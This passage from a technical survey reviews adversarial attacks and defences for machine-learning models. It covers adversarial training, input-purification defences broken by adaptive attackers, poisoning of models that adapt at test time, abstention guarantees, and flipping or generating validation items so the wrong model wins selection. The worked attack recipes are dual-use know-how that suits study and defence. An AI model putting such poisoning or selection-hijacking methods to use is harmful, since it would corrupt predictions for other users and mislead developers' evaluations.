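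*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects results for 186 such image classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them all with the same strong set of attacks. The table gives the accuracy of the most robust model for each image dataset, and how much less accurate adversarially trained models are on average than ordinary models of the same design on unaltered images.

| Pictures | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack | Average cost in accuracy |
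|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 8 of 255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds) | 8 of 255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds) | 4 of 255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

The last column uses only models for which Bunzel found an ordinary model of exactly the same design. The paper's headline figure for CIFAR-100 is larger, at 17.5 points, because it includes comparisons between similar designs. At least one of these comparisons seems to be wrong. It puts the most robust model 20.2 points behind a counterpart with 95.34% accuracy, but elsewhere the paper gives 95.34% as that counterpart's accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is much easier. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the table may understate what is now possible.

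Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how common attacks are. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary model is right 99.5% of the time. If we assume that an attack of this size always fools it, then by Goodfellow's formula from the first section, the robust model is better only if at least 7.3% of inputs come from attackers. That share seems implausibly high for a photo app, but it may well be realistic for a filter that people constantly try to get past. An error that lets an attacker through may also do far more harm than an ordinary one, which would lower the threshold.

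Adversarial training also requires much more computation than ordinary training, and Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) point out in *TARO* that it usually protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. An inspection similarly protects only the input it covers, but the predictor at least knows which input that is.

### Cleaning the input before the model sees it

Since retraining takes a lot of computation, many researchers have tried to defend a finished model while it is in use. Some of these defences alter each input to remove whatever the attacker may have added. Others adjust the model's parameters or internal signals to suit the input (the next section covers the problems with models that keep learning from their test data). Both kinds run an optimisation for every prediction, and their inventors reported impressive results.

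Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, retested nine of these defences against attackers who knew exactly how each one worked. The accuracy originally reported under attack was too high for all nine. Four of them made an already robust model less robust. The table shows accuracies for five of the nine on CIFAR-10 pictures under attack.

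| What the defence does | Reported | Re-tested | Same model without the defence | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer that solves a differential equation | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times |
| Adds noise to the input and then optimises it | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times |
| Optimises the input towards a hand-made goal | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
| Cleans the input with a self-supervised network | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |
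| Cleans the input with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |

The last defence in the table adds real protection to a model that had none, but much less than adversarial training provides with no extra time per prediction.

The original tests were flawed in several ways. The inventors of the first defence in the table computed false pictures against the model without the extra layer, then showed them to the defended model. Their attack software returned the original picture whenever it failed to fool the undefended model. That model was fairly robust, so most of the "attacked" pictures were unaltered, and classifying them correctly counted as a success for the defence. This procedure gave an accuracy of 60.9% on 1,000 pictures. When Croce and colleagues altered every picture, still using the undefended model to compute the changes, accuracy fell to 52.2%. In other cases,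 the defence's own optimisation hid the gradient that the attack needed, or its randomness made the gradient unreliable.

Since then, most of the attention has gone to diffusion models, the image generators that learn to turn noise into pictures. A defender adds enough random noise to an input to mask the attacker's changes, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise. The output should then be a natural picture, whatever the attacker did. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue in *DiffBreak* that this reasoning fails because the diffusion model is also a neural network. An attacker who follows the gradient through the whole process can steer the diffusion model into producing a picture that the classifier mislabels.

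Kassis and colleagues also found two faults in earlier tests. The software computed the gradients incorrectly, and the testers cleaned each false picture only once. Cleaning is random, so a picture that fails on one attempt may succeed on the next. If a false picture has a 20% chance of getting through each time, an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. After correcting both faults, Kassis and colleagues measured accuracy under attack at less than 17.2%. Taking a majority vote over many cleaned copies helped somewhat, but a new attack that smoothly changes large areas of the picture still reduced accuracy to about zero.

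Wesego and Rooshenas propose a newer kind of cleaning that adjusts the picture step by step, using the diffusion model at several noise levels. They report that it holds up better than earlier methods against attackers who know the defence, including attacks from *DiffBreak*. They also warn that tests of such defences can severely overstate their strength if the attack does not follow the gradient through every step of the cleaning. Their own test accounts for this, but inventors have so often misjudged the strength of their defences that it seems wise to wait for others to attack this one.

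Simple forms of input cleaning also work much worse when the attacker knows about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) studies AI agents that look at web-shop pages that sellers may have altered to mislead them. With JPEG compression of the images, the agent's accuracy was 40.0% against a seller who did not know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. With added random noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. The test covered only 60 pages, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

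### When to restrict the attacker

Verification works however clever the attacker is, as long as the checked fact is correct. No defence that works through the model has this advantage, and many have failed against a better attack. Verification also does not reduce accuracy on honest inputs. Restricting the attacker in this way is therefore the better choice when an independent record exists and a few inputs account for most of the possible damage, as with the last price in a futures market.

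Cleaning the inputs is of little use for photographs, because a picture has tens of thousands of pixels, none of which matters much alone, and usually nobody has a second copy to compare it with. It also doesn't stop the parents who really buy books. In these cases the model itself has to be robust, and there is much better evidence for adversarial training than for cleaning.

Where both are possible, using them together can work far better than using either alone. Suppose a predictor estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of five readings, with weights that add up to 1. Each reading has an independent error of variance 1. An attacker who does not know these errors can change the readings, as long as the squares of her changes add up to no more than 10. The expected squared error is the variance of the estimate plus the square of the shift she causes.

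| | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|
| No reading verified | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| One reading verified | 1.80 | 0.73 |

Without verification, equal weights are already the best, so changing the model doesn't reduce the error. Verifying one reading cuts the error by 18% if the model stays the same, and by two thirds if the model then gives that reading 73% of the weight. Spreading the weight evenly, which is how Globerson and Roweis made classifiers robust to deletions, is the right response when the attacker can reach every input, but not when the predictor can protect some of them.

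*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) makes the same point about people. It considers a lender that chooses the weights of a linear score and the rate at which it audits each feature. In the paper's example, an applicant is one point short of a loan, and each unit of income, credentials or declared assets adds a point. Getting the loan is worth 1 to her and being caught faking costs her 1, so being caught leaves her 2 worse off than getting the loan. The risk of an audit therefore adds twice the audit rate to the cost of each fake. She can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, fake a higher income for 0.3 or fake assets for 0.2. If the lender audits 5% of claims, the fakes cost 0.4 and 0.3, so she fakes her assets. If it audits 40%, they cost 1.1 and 1.0, so she earns the credential.

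If the applicant is still one point short, a lender that never audits could get the same result only by cutting the weight on income to a half and the weight on assets to a third, so that each fake costs as much as the credential. Those cuts would take deserved points from honest applicants with good incomes or savings, whereas audits let the lender keep the full weights.

By the paper's formula, the lender needs to audit only 15% of income claims and 20% of asset claims, rather than 40%. Further audits deter nobody and lead the lender to wrongly accuse more honest applicants, so Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that the best rate is the lowest one that prevents faking. The applicant responds only to the audit rate multiplied by what she stands to lose, so the lender could also halve the rate, double the potential loss and deter her just as well. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a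 planner who counts the harm of false accusations prefers frequent audits with mild penalties, but a lender that bears none of that harm will prefer rare audits with severe ones.

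## What if the model keeps learning from the data it is tested on?

In the attacks described so far, a false input changes only the predictions made from that input. But some deployed models keep learning from the data they receive, and an attacker can then change the predictions made from other people's inputs without touching those inputs.

This practice is called test-time adaptation, and it can help a great deal when conditions change after training. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) tested an image classifier that was right on 93.0% of ordinary pictures but only 19.2% of pictures with badly distorted contrast. After it had adapted to 40 batches of unlabelled distorted pictures, it was right on 84.3% of them.

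Without labels, a model has to adapt to something else. Many image networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale each internal value z:

z' = γ(z − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that value, and γ and β are parameters learned in training. A fixed model uses the μ and σ of its training data. The simplest kind of adaptation recomputes μ and σ from the current batch of inputs, so a foggy picture is compared with other foggy pictures.

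A popular method called TENT also changes γ and β to lower the entropy of the model's predictions, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to each class. Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally probable. TENT therefore makes the model's existing predictions more confident, whether or not they are correct.

### How one input affects the others

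Suppose five users each submit a picture, and one unit in the network produces the values 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9. Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is 2.83. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the layer turns the 9 into 1.77. Suppose also that the network answers "stop sign" when this number is positive.

The user whose picture gave 5 now submits one that gives 45. The mean rises to 12 and the standard deviation to 16.7, so the 9 becomes −0.18. The network no longer recognises the stop sign, although nobody altered its picture.

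In a batch of n inputs, changing one value by v moves the mean by only v/n, so an attacker usually needs to control several inputs in a large batch. But a network may have dozens of normalisation layers, and a shift in one carries over to the next. If the model recomputes μ and σ for every batch, this damage ends with the batch, but changes to γ and β, or to a running average, also affect later users.

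### What the attack studies found

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, studied the effect within a single batch of 200 pictures. The attacker picked another user's picture and a wrong label for it, then designed her own pictures to make the model give that label. On ImageNet-C, a standard set of blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged photographs, she succeeded at least 92.8% of the time against all six adaptation methods when she controlled 5% of the batch. On CIFAR-10-C, a damaged version of the small CIFAR-10 pictures, she succeeded only about 25% of the time with 5% of the batch, and needed 20% to succeed more than 80% of the time. In an attack meant to cause errors in general, she controlled 10% of an ImageNet-C batch and raised the error rate on everyone else's pictures from 48% to 79% when the model adapted only its normalisation statistics.

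This attacker knew the model's current parameters and could see the other pictures in the batch, which an ordinary customer of an online service cannot do. In the main tests, her own pictures could also look like anything. When she could change each pixel by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale, she needed to control 16% of an ImageNet-C batch to be almost certain of success.

Cong and colleagues gave their attacker much less information. She knew which adaptation method the service used, but not its model or other users' inputs. She prepared her pictures on a substitute model or added random noise to them. In the most striking result, ten such pictures lowered a classifier's accuracy from 76.2% to 41.8%.

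That classifier used a method called DUA, which keeps running averages of μ and σ. The weight given to each new picture starts at about 10% and declines towards 0.5%. The first ten pictures therefore determine more than half of the stored averages, which gives an attacker who arrives first a lot of influence. Ten false pictures that arrive after several hundred legitimate ones would determine only about 5% of the averages.

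The damage also wears off. In another test, a DUA model that received 500 poisoned pictures followed by 500 unpoisoned ones reached 66.2% accuracy on blurred pictures, compared with 44.4% when the unpoisoned ones came first. Mixing poisoned and unpoisoned data also weakened the attack. When a fifth of the batches sent to a TENT model were poisoned, its accuracy fell by between 2.9 and 11.6 percentage points, depending on the type of picture.

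Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argued that unrealistic assumptions had made the danger seem greater than it was. Their attacker knows only the original model, which may be public, and cannot see other users' inputs or attack before adaptation begins. The attacker trains a copy of the adapting model on the answers to their own queries and uses it to design the attack images. Under these restrictions, the 2023 attacks raised TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C from 19.7% to only 26.0% (Wu and colleagues' method) and 33.8% (Cong and colleagues' method). Two new attacks were much more effective against some adaptation methods but hardly affected others.

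| Adaptation method | Error with no attack | Error under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed model) | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| TENT | 19.7% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% |

An operator who expects attacks would thus do better with a fixed model than with TENT, and much better still with CoTTA or ROID. Both methods update the model slowly, by averaging new parameters with old ones, and keep pulling it back towards its original state.

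Even these tests favour the attacker in some ways, since she supplies half of all the inputs and may change each pixel by up to 30% of its full range. But her pictures seem to have arrived in separate batches. If so, she could do harm only through lasting changes to the model, and not through the shared mean that Wu and colleagues exploited. A service that mixes customers' inputs in one batch may therefore be more exposed than the table suggests.

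Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, do assume mixed batches. Their attacker also knows only the original model, but she wants errors only on pictures that carry a trigger, such as a patch stuck on a real object. She succeeds about 90% of the time, and the model's other predictions keep roughly their usual mix of classes. An operator without labels can monitor little besides that mix, so this attack would be hard to notice.

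Similar work has begun on other systems. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) examines language models that update their weights on users' queries, and *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) examines models that adapt separately for each participant in a shared network.

### Replacing the mean with the median

The attacker in the five-picture example succeeded because one extreme value can move a mean by any amount. *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the mean with the median, the middle value when the values are put in order. The other four values in the example are 1, 2, 3 and 9, so the median stays between 2 and 3 whatever she submits. In general, the median stays within the range of the honest values as long as the attacker controls less than half of all the values.

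Park and colleagues tested this defence against an attacker who knew about it and saw the whole batch. The table gives results for models that adapt only their normalisation statistics.

| Pictures and share altered | Targeted success, mean | Targeted success, median | Error with no attack, mean | Error with no attack, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, 20% | 83.9% | 19.2% | 14.9% | 15.2% |
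| CIFAR-100-C, 20% | 91.8% | 2.8% | 40.1% | 40.8% |
| ImageNet-C, 10% | 97.8% | 0.4% | 66.6% | 69.6% |

The defence barely reduces accuracy on the small images and reduces it by about three percentage points on ImageNet-C. It weakens as the attacker controls more of the batch. When she controlled 40% of a CIFAR-10-C batch, her attack succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 99% against the mean.

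The method may remain vulnerable partly because it still computes the spread σ from an average, that of the squared distances from the median. In the example, the false picture raises this spread from 3 to 19. The stop sign's value stays positive but falls from 2 to 0.32, so a small disturbance in a later layer could still reverse the answer. Park and colleagues also tried a median-based spread, which resisted attacks well but made the model much less accurate.

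Wu and colleagues kept the mean but mixed in the training statistics, which an attacker cannot change. Giving the training statistics 60% of the weight hardly affected accuracy. Combined with adversarial training, this defence reduced the success rate of targeted attacks on ImageNet-C to about 20% when a tenth of the batch was malicious.

Filtering out suspicious inputs is less reliable. Su and colleagues had a TENT-like model ignore pictures it classified with low confidence, which cut its error under one of their attacks from 73.9% to 35.9%. Under their other attack, which uses pictures that the model misclassifies with high confidence, the error fell only from 54.1% to 46.2%. When they also required consistent answers on modified copies of each picture and averaged the model's parameters over time, the error was about 20% under both attacks, almost the same as TENT's error with no attack.

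Cong and colleagues found that adversarial training stopped their attack, but each round of training took about 13 times as long and the model became less accurate. JPEG compression, coarser colours and random resizing did not stop it. An operator can also avoid the problem by adapting the model to each input separately and then discarding the changes, though Wu and colleagues note that this usually performs worse than adapting to a whole batch.

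### Letting the model refuse to answer

These defences have held up in particular tests, but they come with no guarantee on how many errors an attacker can cause. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved such a guarantee for a learner that may refuse to classify some inputs. The unlabelled test data help it to decide which inputs to refuse, but do not change the classifier itself. The order of events is as follows:

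1. The learner trains a classifier h on n labelled examples from an honest source.
2. The same source produces n honest test inputs.
3. The attacker, who knows h, the honest inputs and the learner's whole method, replaces as many of them as she likes with anything she likes.
4. The learner looks at the resulting test set, without labels, and decides which inputs to classify with h and which to reject.

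Refusing is necessary because h will almost always have some errors. An attacker who finds an input that h misclassifies can fill the whole test set with copies of it, giving an error rate of 100%. Inputs unlike anything in the training data are another problem. A classifier of lung scans trained before 2019 could not have learned what COVID-19 looks like.

Rejecting everything would prevent all errors but make the learner useless, so the guarantee also limits how many honest inputs it rejects. It assumes that the correct labels follow some rule in a known class with VC dimension d. This is the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For intervals on a line, d is 2: an interval can contain either, both or neither of two points, but it can't contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner misclassifies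 at most a fraction ε of the test set and rejects at most a fraction ε of the original honest inputs, where

ε = √(2d log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n

For intervals, with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test inputs and δ = 1%, ε is 7.6%. With a million of each it is 0.9%.

Intervals also show why seeing the test set helps. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" inside some unknown interval and "no" outside it, and all the training examples happen to be "no". The interval must lie in a gap between neighbouring examples, but it could be any gap. A learner that rejected every gap would reject nearly everything. A learner that sees the test set can reject only the gaps that contain more than, say, 50 test inputs and answer "no" everywhere else. It then makes at most 50 errors, because the interval fits inside a single gap. It also rejects few honest inputs, since these would rarely cluster in a gap that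 contains no training examples. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that guarantees of this kind provably require unlabelled test examples.

The general algorithm, Rejectron, looks for another rule in the class that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than εn of the test inputs not yet rejected, where n is the size of the whole test set. It rejects every input on which the two disagree, and repeats this until no such rule is left. The correct rule is always one of the candidates, so when the search ends, h is wrong on at most εn accepted inputs. The algorithm never rejects a training example, so it also rejects few honest test inputs, which come from the same source.

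The guarantee has practical limits. It counts errors as a share of the whole test set, so if the learner rejects 90% of the inputs, an ε of 7.6% would allow it to be wrong on three quarters of those it accepts. An attacker may also be able to get a particular honest input rejected, for instance by surrounding it with false inputs. For a class with a VC dimension of a million, which is modest for neural networks, ε would be about 25% even with a billion examples.

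The guarantee also doesn't help the insurer from the first section. It protects against misclassifying what is on the form, but the applicant has put false information on the form. The theory fits a filter for forbidden pictures better, because whether an altered picture is forbidden still depends on what it shows. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that such a filter could run daily and flag the rejected pictures for inspection.

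Later work has mostly reduced the computation. Rejectron must repeatedly find the rule with the fewest errors on artificially relabelled data, which can be very hard. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) needs only a learner that copes with labelling errors in one direction, and shows that no weaker tool would be enough. For rules that divide the space with a flat boundary, *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives a method that is fast for any fixed error rate if the training inputs follow a normal distribution. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) extends such guarantees to labels that no rule in the class fits perfectly.

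A learner might instead accept or reject the test set as a whole. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that this is no easier in general than accepting or rejecting each test point separately.

### When inputs arrive one at a time

Rejectron needs the whole test set before it answers. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) considers a learner that must answer or abstain on each input as it arrives, while an attacker can insert any number of inputs. Every wrong answer counts against the learner, but abstaining counts only if the attacker did not insert the input. The learner then sees the correct label, which a model doing test-time adaptation never sees. A processor is in this position when it predicts which way a program will branch so that it can start work early, because it soon finds out the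 correct branch and can abstain by waiting until then.

How well the learner can do depends on whether it knows the distribution of honest inputs. If it does, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, have it keep track of all the rules that fit the labels so far. It measures how much uncertainty is left among them by

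Θ = Σ βᵏρ_k, for k from 0 to d

where ρ_k is the probability that the remaining rules can label k random honest inputs in every possible way, and β is a number the learner chooses. For each new input, it works out what Θ would become under either label. If both values are still large, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that leaves the larger Θ, so a wrong answer removes at least a quarter of the uncertainty. Since Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵈ and never falls below 1, the number of mistakes is at most

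d log(1 + β)/log(4/3)

Over T inputs, the learner abstains on at most 2T/β honest inputs on average. If d = 2 and both T and β are one million, it makes at most 96 mistakes and, on average, abstains on at most two honest inputs, however many inputs the attacker inserts. The mistake bound in the 2023 result grew with d² instead of d.

A learner that does not know the honest distribution does much worse. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proved that its mistakes and needless abstentions together must grow at least as fast as √T, even when d is 1. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) gave the first method for every class with a finite VC dimension, with errors growing roughly as T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues lowered this to √(dT) and proved that no method can do better in general. For a million inputs and d = 2, that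 is on the order of 1,400 mistakes and as many needless abstentions.

This last result assumes that the attacker fixes her inputs in advance. If she can react to the learner's answers, Blanchard and colleagues give comparable guarantees only for certain classes, with much larger bounds. For linear classifiers with p inputs, the bounds include a factor of p⁵.

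## How can a few altered test items make the wrong model win?

An attacker who wants developers to choose the wrong model may need to change very few test items, because the choice depends only on the difference between the candidate models' scores.

### Counting the changes

Changing k of a test's n items can change a model's score on at most those k items, so its accuracy moves by at most k/n. The gap between two models can move by up to 2k/n, because one change can make one model's right answer wrong and the other's wrong answer right.

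Suppose a validation set has 10,000 pictures, each labelled "safe" or "unsafe", and a developer is choosing between models A and B. Both are right on 8,800 pictures and both are wrong on 400. They disagree on the other 800, where A is right on 450 and B on 350, so A scores 92.5% and B 91.5%. An attacker who prefers B flips the labels of 51 pictures that only A had classified correctly, which is 0.51% of all the labels. A is now right on 399 of the 800 pictures and B on 401, so B wins by 92.01% to 91.99%.

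A's original lead was very unlikely to be due to chance. If the two models were equally good, one would lead by 100 or more on the 800 disputed pictures in only about one test in 2,500. A larger validation set would make the lead more certain, but the attacker could still reverse it by flipping slightly more than half as many labels as the number of pictures A led by. If she flipped 100 labels, B would lead by as much as A had, and a significance test would support the wrong choice just as strongly.

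The attack is this cheap only if she knows which pictures to change.

| What the attacker does | Average change in A's lead per picture | Pictures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Flips labels where only A is right | −2 | 51 |
| Flips labels at random among B's errors | −1.06 | about 95 |
| Deletes pictures that only A gets right | −1 | 101 |
| Flips labels at random in the whole set | −0.02 | more than 5,000 |

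The second row describes an attacker who has B but has never seen A. She takes some of the pictures that B got wrong and changes their labels to match B's answers. A made the same mistake on 400 of B's 850 errors, and changing those labels raises A's score too, so she needs almost twice as many changes. She could also leave every label correct and alter the pictures slightly, as Tao and colleagues did, so that A misclassifies them and B does not.

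These limits apply to accuracy, which counts every item equally. But many developers compare models by cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the labelled answer. A single item can raise this average without limit. If a model with an average loss of 0.3 gave the labelled answer for one picture a probability of one in a million, its loss on that picture is 13.8. A few false labels can therefore ruin the score of a model that is usually right and very confident.

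### Errors that nobody planted

Many test sets already contain more wrong labels than this attacker needs. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten widely used test sets. They flagged items for which a trained model confidently predicted a different label, then showed each flagged item to five crowdworkers, who confirmed about half of the errors on average. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten test sets, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.1% for a collection of quick sketches. The estimate was 0.54% for CIFAR-10, about the share our attacker changed, and 5.8% for ImageNet.

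Those figures are minimums, because the search could miss errors that the model did not flag. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel all of ImageNet's validation pictures and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the pictures showed objects from several classes, so a correct label was often only one of several possible answers.

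Accidental errors usually do much less harm than planted ones. If 12% of the labels in our example were wrong, about 96 of the 800 disputed labels would be wrong, and B would overtake A only if at least 74 of those errors favoured B. Errors unrelated to the models would almost never be that lopsided. On average, they would shrink A's lead by about a quarter.

However, label errors can help some models more than others. A model trained on labels from the same source may learn the annotators' habits and gain marks by repeating their mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues looked for this in 34 ImageNet models. Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking, but it greatly changed the order on the 1,428 mislabelled pictures for which the workers had agreed on a new label. NASNet, a large network, fell from first place to 29th on these pictures, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to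 first. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on correct labels if such pictures made up 9% of the test instead of 2.9%.

The selection method may explain part of this reversal. An ImageNet picture entered the group only if a ResNet-50's predictions conflicted with its label and workers preferred the label derived from those predictions. This favours ResNet-50, which rose to second place, and probably similar networks such as ResNet-18.

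### When corrections change the ranking

Audits from 2025 and 2026 have found far more errors, but correcting them has often left rankings almost unchanged. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, studied image tests that keep only the pictures existing models get wrong. This filter collects wrongly labelled pictures because a model's correct answer is marked wrong when the label is wrong. The study covered 103 classifiers, including a main group of 66 trained on ImageNet's labels. Of the ImageNet pictures that all 66 missed, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the pictures. These figures imply that the filter kept about 21% of the wrongly labelled pictures but only 1.7% of the correctly labelled ones.

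One published test of this kind, ImageNet-Hard, takes about half its pictures from ImageNet, and 32% of those had no correct label. Even so, when Guo rescored 103 models against the objects that annotators had found in these pictures, the top ten moved by at most two places. The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.93, so only about 3.5% of model pairs changed order. *From Small to Large* (2026) similarly reports that removing 125 medical questions with doubtful answers raised the scores of all twelve models by two to three points and changed their order only by breaking a tie. However, an AI model rather than a doctor had judged the answers.

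Rankings changed much more on tests of translating questions into SQL, the database query language. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found errors in 52.8% of the examples in one such benchmark and 62.8% in another. For instance, the reference answer to a question about grades 1 to 12 also counted kindergarten pupils. They then sampled 100 examples from the full version of the first benchmark, corrected the 48 faulty ones, and retested 16 systems. The leader fell to seventh, the runner-up fell to eleventh, and a system called CHESS rose from seventh to joint first as its score went from 62% to 81%. With only 100 questions, some of these changes may reflect the choice of sample, but a 19-point rise is probably too large to be explained that way.

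In two of the corrected questions, the annotators had forgotten to exclude duplicates from a count. CHESS excluded them and was marked wrong, while a weaker system made the same mistake as the annotators and was marked right. Correcting each reference answer reversed both results, which moved the gap between the two systems by two marks.

Correcting labels can also favour one type of model over another. Volkov and colleagues found that the new ImageNet labels raised accuracy by up to 1.2% for classifiers trained on labelled pictures but by 5–6% for language models that accept images. A language model that trailed a classifier by two points under the old labels could therefore lead under the new ones. The classifiers had probably learned some of ImageNet's labelling patterns, which would have kept their scores higher under the old labels.

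The choice of items to check can also favour one model. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to audit six benchmarks. After the corrections, three leading models kept their order on four benchmarks, but GPT-5.6-Sol moved into first place on the other two, PHYBench and UGPhysics. Its PHYBench score rose from 26.5%, the lowest of the three, to 90.2%, just ahead of its rivals' 89.9% and 87.6%. But on both of these benchmarks, the physicists had checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt and removed the faulty ones, so they would have missed faulty questions that only its rivals had failed.

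An attacker could exploit this without introducing any false labels. Suppose 12% of the labels in our example are wrong, spread evenly over the disputed pictures. If she corrects only the 54 wrong labels where B lost a mark, B wins by 404 to 396. Anyone who checked her corrections would find them all accurate. If she had also corrected the 42 where A lost one, A would have stayed ahead by 438 to 362.

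Faulty marking can change rankings even when the questions are sound. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026), Liu examined a test in which AI agents handle airline customers. The marking program graded an attempt only if the conversation ended in a particular way. One general-purpose agent often ended it differently, so about half of its attempts counted as failures without being graded. Grading them closed its 13-point gap to a specialised agent and reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise comparisons between runs. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), correcting a marking fault lowered the overall pass rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. The drop varied between agents from 24.0 to 33.6 points, enough to change which ones were in the leading group.

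Rankings therefore seem fairly safe even with many errors, as long as the errors affect all the models about equally. A few errors may still change the ranking if the attacker chooses ones that all favour the same model. Her changes may also last a long time. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, notes that developers rarely revisit a benchmark's labels after its release and often copy them, errors included, into later benchmarks.

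Wrong labels can also hide a model's weaknesses. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reports that after fifteen popular benchmarks were cleaned up, leading models still failed on simple tasks such as primary-school arithmetic problems. In the original versions, these failures were hard to tell apart from faults in the tests.

### Generating a validation set that favours one model

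In MOSHI, the attack on model selection by Petrucci and colleagues, the attacker does not flip labels but replaces validation items with ones produced by a generative model. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker measures the property she wants, the hijack metric m, in every candidate model.
2. She gives each candidate c a penalty weight α_c = (m_max − m_c)/(m_max − m_min), where m_max and m_min are the highest and lowest values among the candidates.
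3. She trains a generator to produce labelled items on which the candidates with high weights do badly.
4. She puts these items into the validation set, and the developer picks the model with the lowest average loss, as usual.

Suppose an attacker wants a slow model to win, and the three candidates take 10, 20 and 40 milliseconds per prediction. Their weights are 1, 0.67 and 0, so the generator puts the most emphasis on raising the fastest model's loss, less on raising the second's, and none on raising the slowest's.

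The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder. It consists of an encoder, which compresses an item into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the item from those numbers and its label. After training, the decoder can turn random numbers into new items. The attacker trains it to minimise

(R + K − H)²

where R measures how badly the decoder rebuilds real items, K measures how far the lists of numbers depart from a standard normal distribution, and H is the average over all candidates of α_c times the candidate's loss on generated items. K is there so that random numbers will work as input for the decoder.

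This formula has two apparent weaknesses. It penalises the unwanted models but doesn't reward a low loss on the preferred one, whose weight is zero, so if the false items confuse every model, the preferred one may lose as well. Because of the square, the formula also reaches its minimum when H equals R + K, so the generator can do well by letting R and H rise together. In the training run that Petrucci and colleagues plotted, the two followed the same trend, and the finished items looked so little like real ones that anyone who opened the file would probably notice.

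### What the experiments found

Petrucci and colleagues tried attacks with three aims: to make a model win that generalises worse, one that runs slower, or one that uses more energy. They measured energy use with a simulator of specialised chips and also counted the network's active units, a number closely related to energy use. The candidates were 180 simple networks for MNIST's digits, 42 larger ones for CIFAR-10's small pictures, and 16 for Speech Commands, a set of one-second recordings of spoken words.

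The preprint reports an average success rate of 75.42%. An attack counts as a success if the chosen model is worse in the intended way by any amount. The figure is an unweighted average of 66 success rates, some based on a single attack and others on 18. The averages by aim are 99% for worse generalisation, 81% for simulated energy use, and 62% each for running time and active units.

The 99% is less impressive than it looks, because a validation set of pure noise would select a model more or less at random, and a random candidate almost always generalises worse than the best one. The random candidate would also be slower about half the time if the best model were of average speed. Neither version of the paper compares MOSHI with such noise, so it is unclear how much of its success comes from steering the choice of model and how much from merely making that choice more random.

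Both versions report how much the chosen model changed when the attacker replaced the whole validation set and the developer chose among all the candidate models. Each ratio in the table is the value for the model chosen under attack divided by the value for the model chosen normally. The attacker wants a ratio above 1. Where two figures appear, the first is for an attacker who has the trained candidates and the second is for one who doesn't.

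| Aim | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Speech Commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher loss on new data | 21.27 | 1.12, 1.18 | 4.14, 2.32 |
| Longer running time | 3.82 | 0.77, 1.00 | 0.80 |
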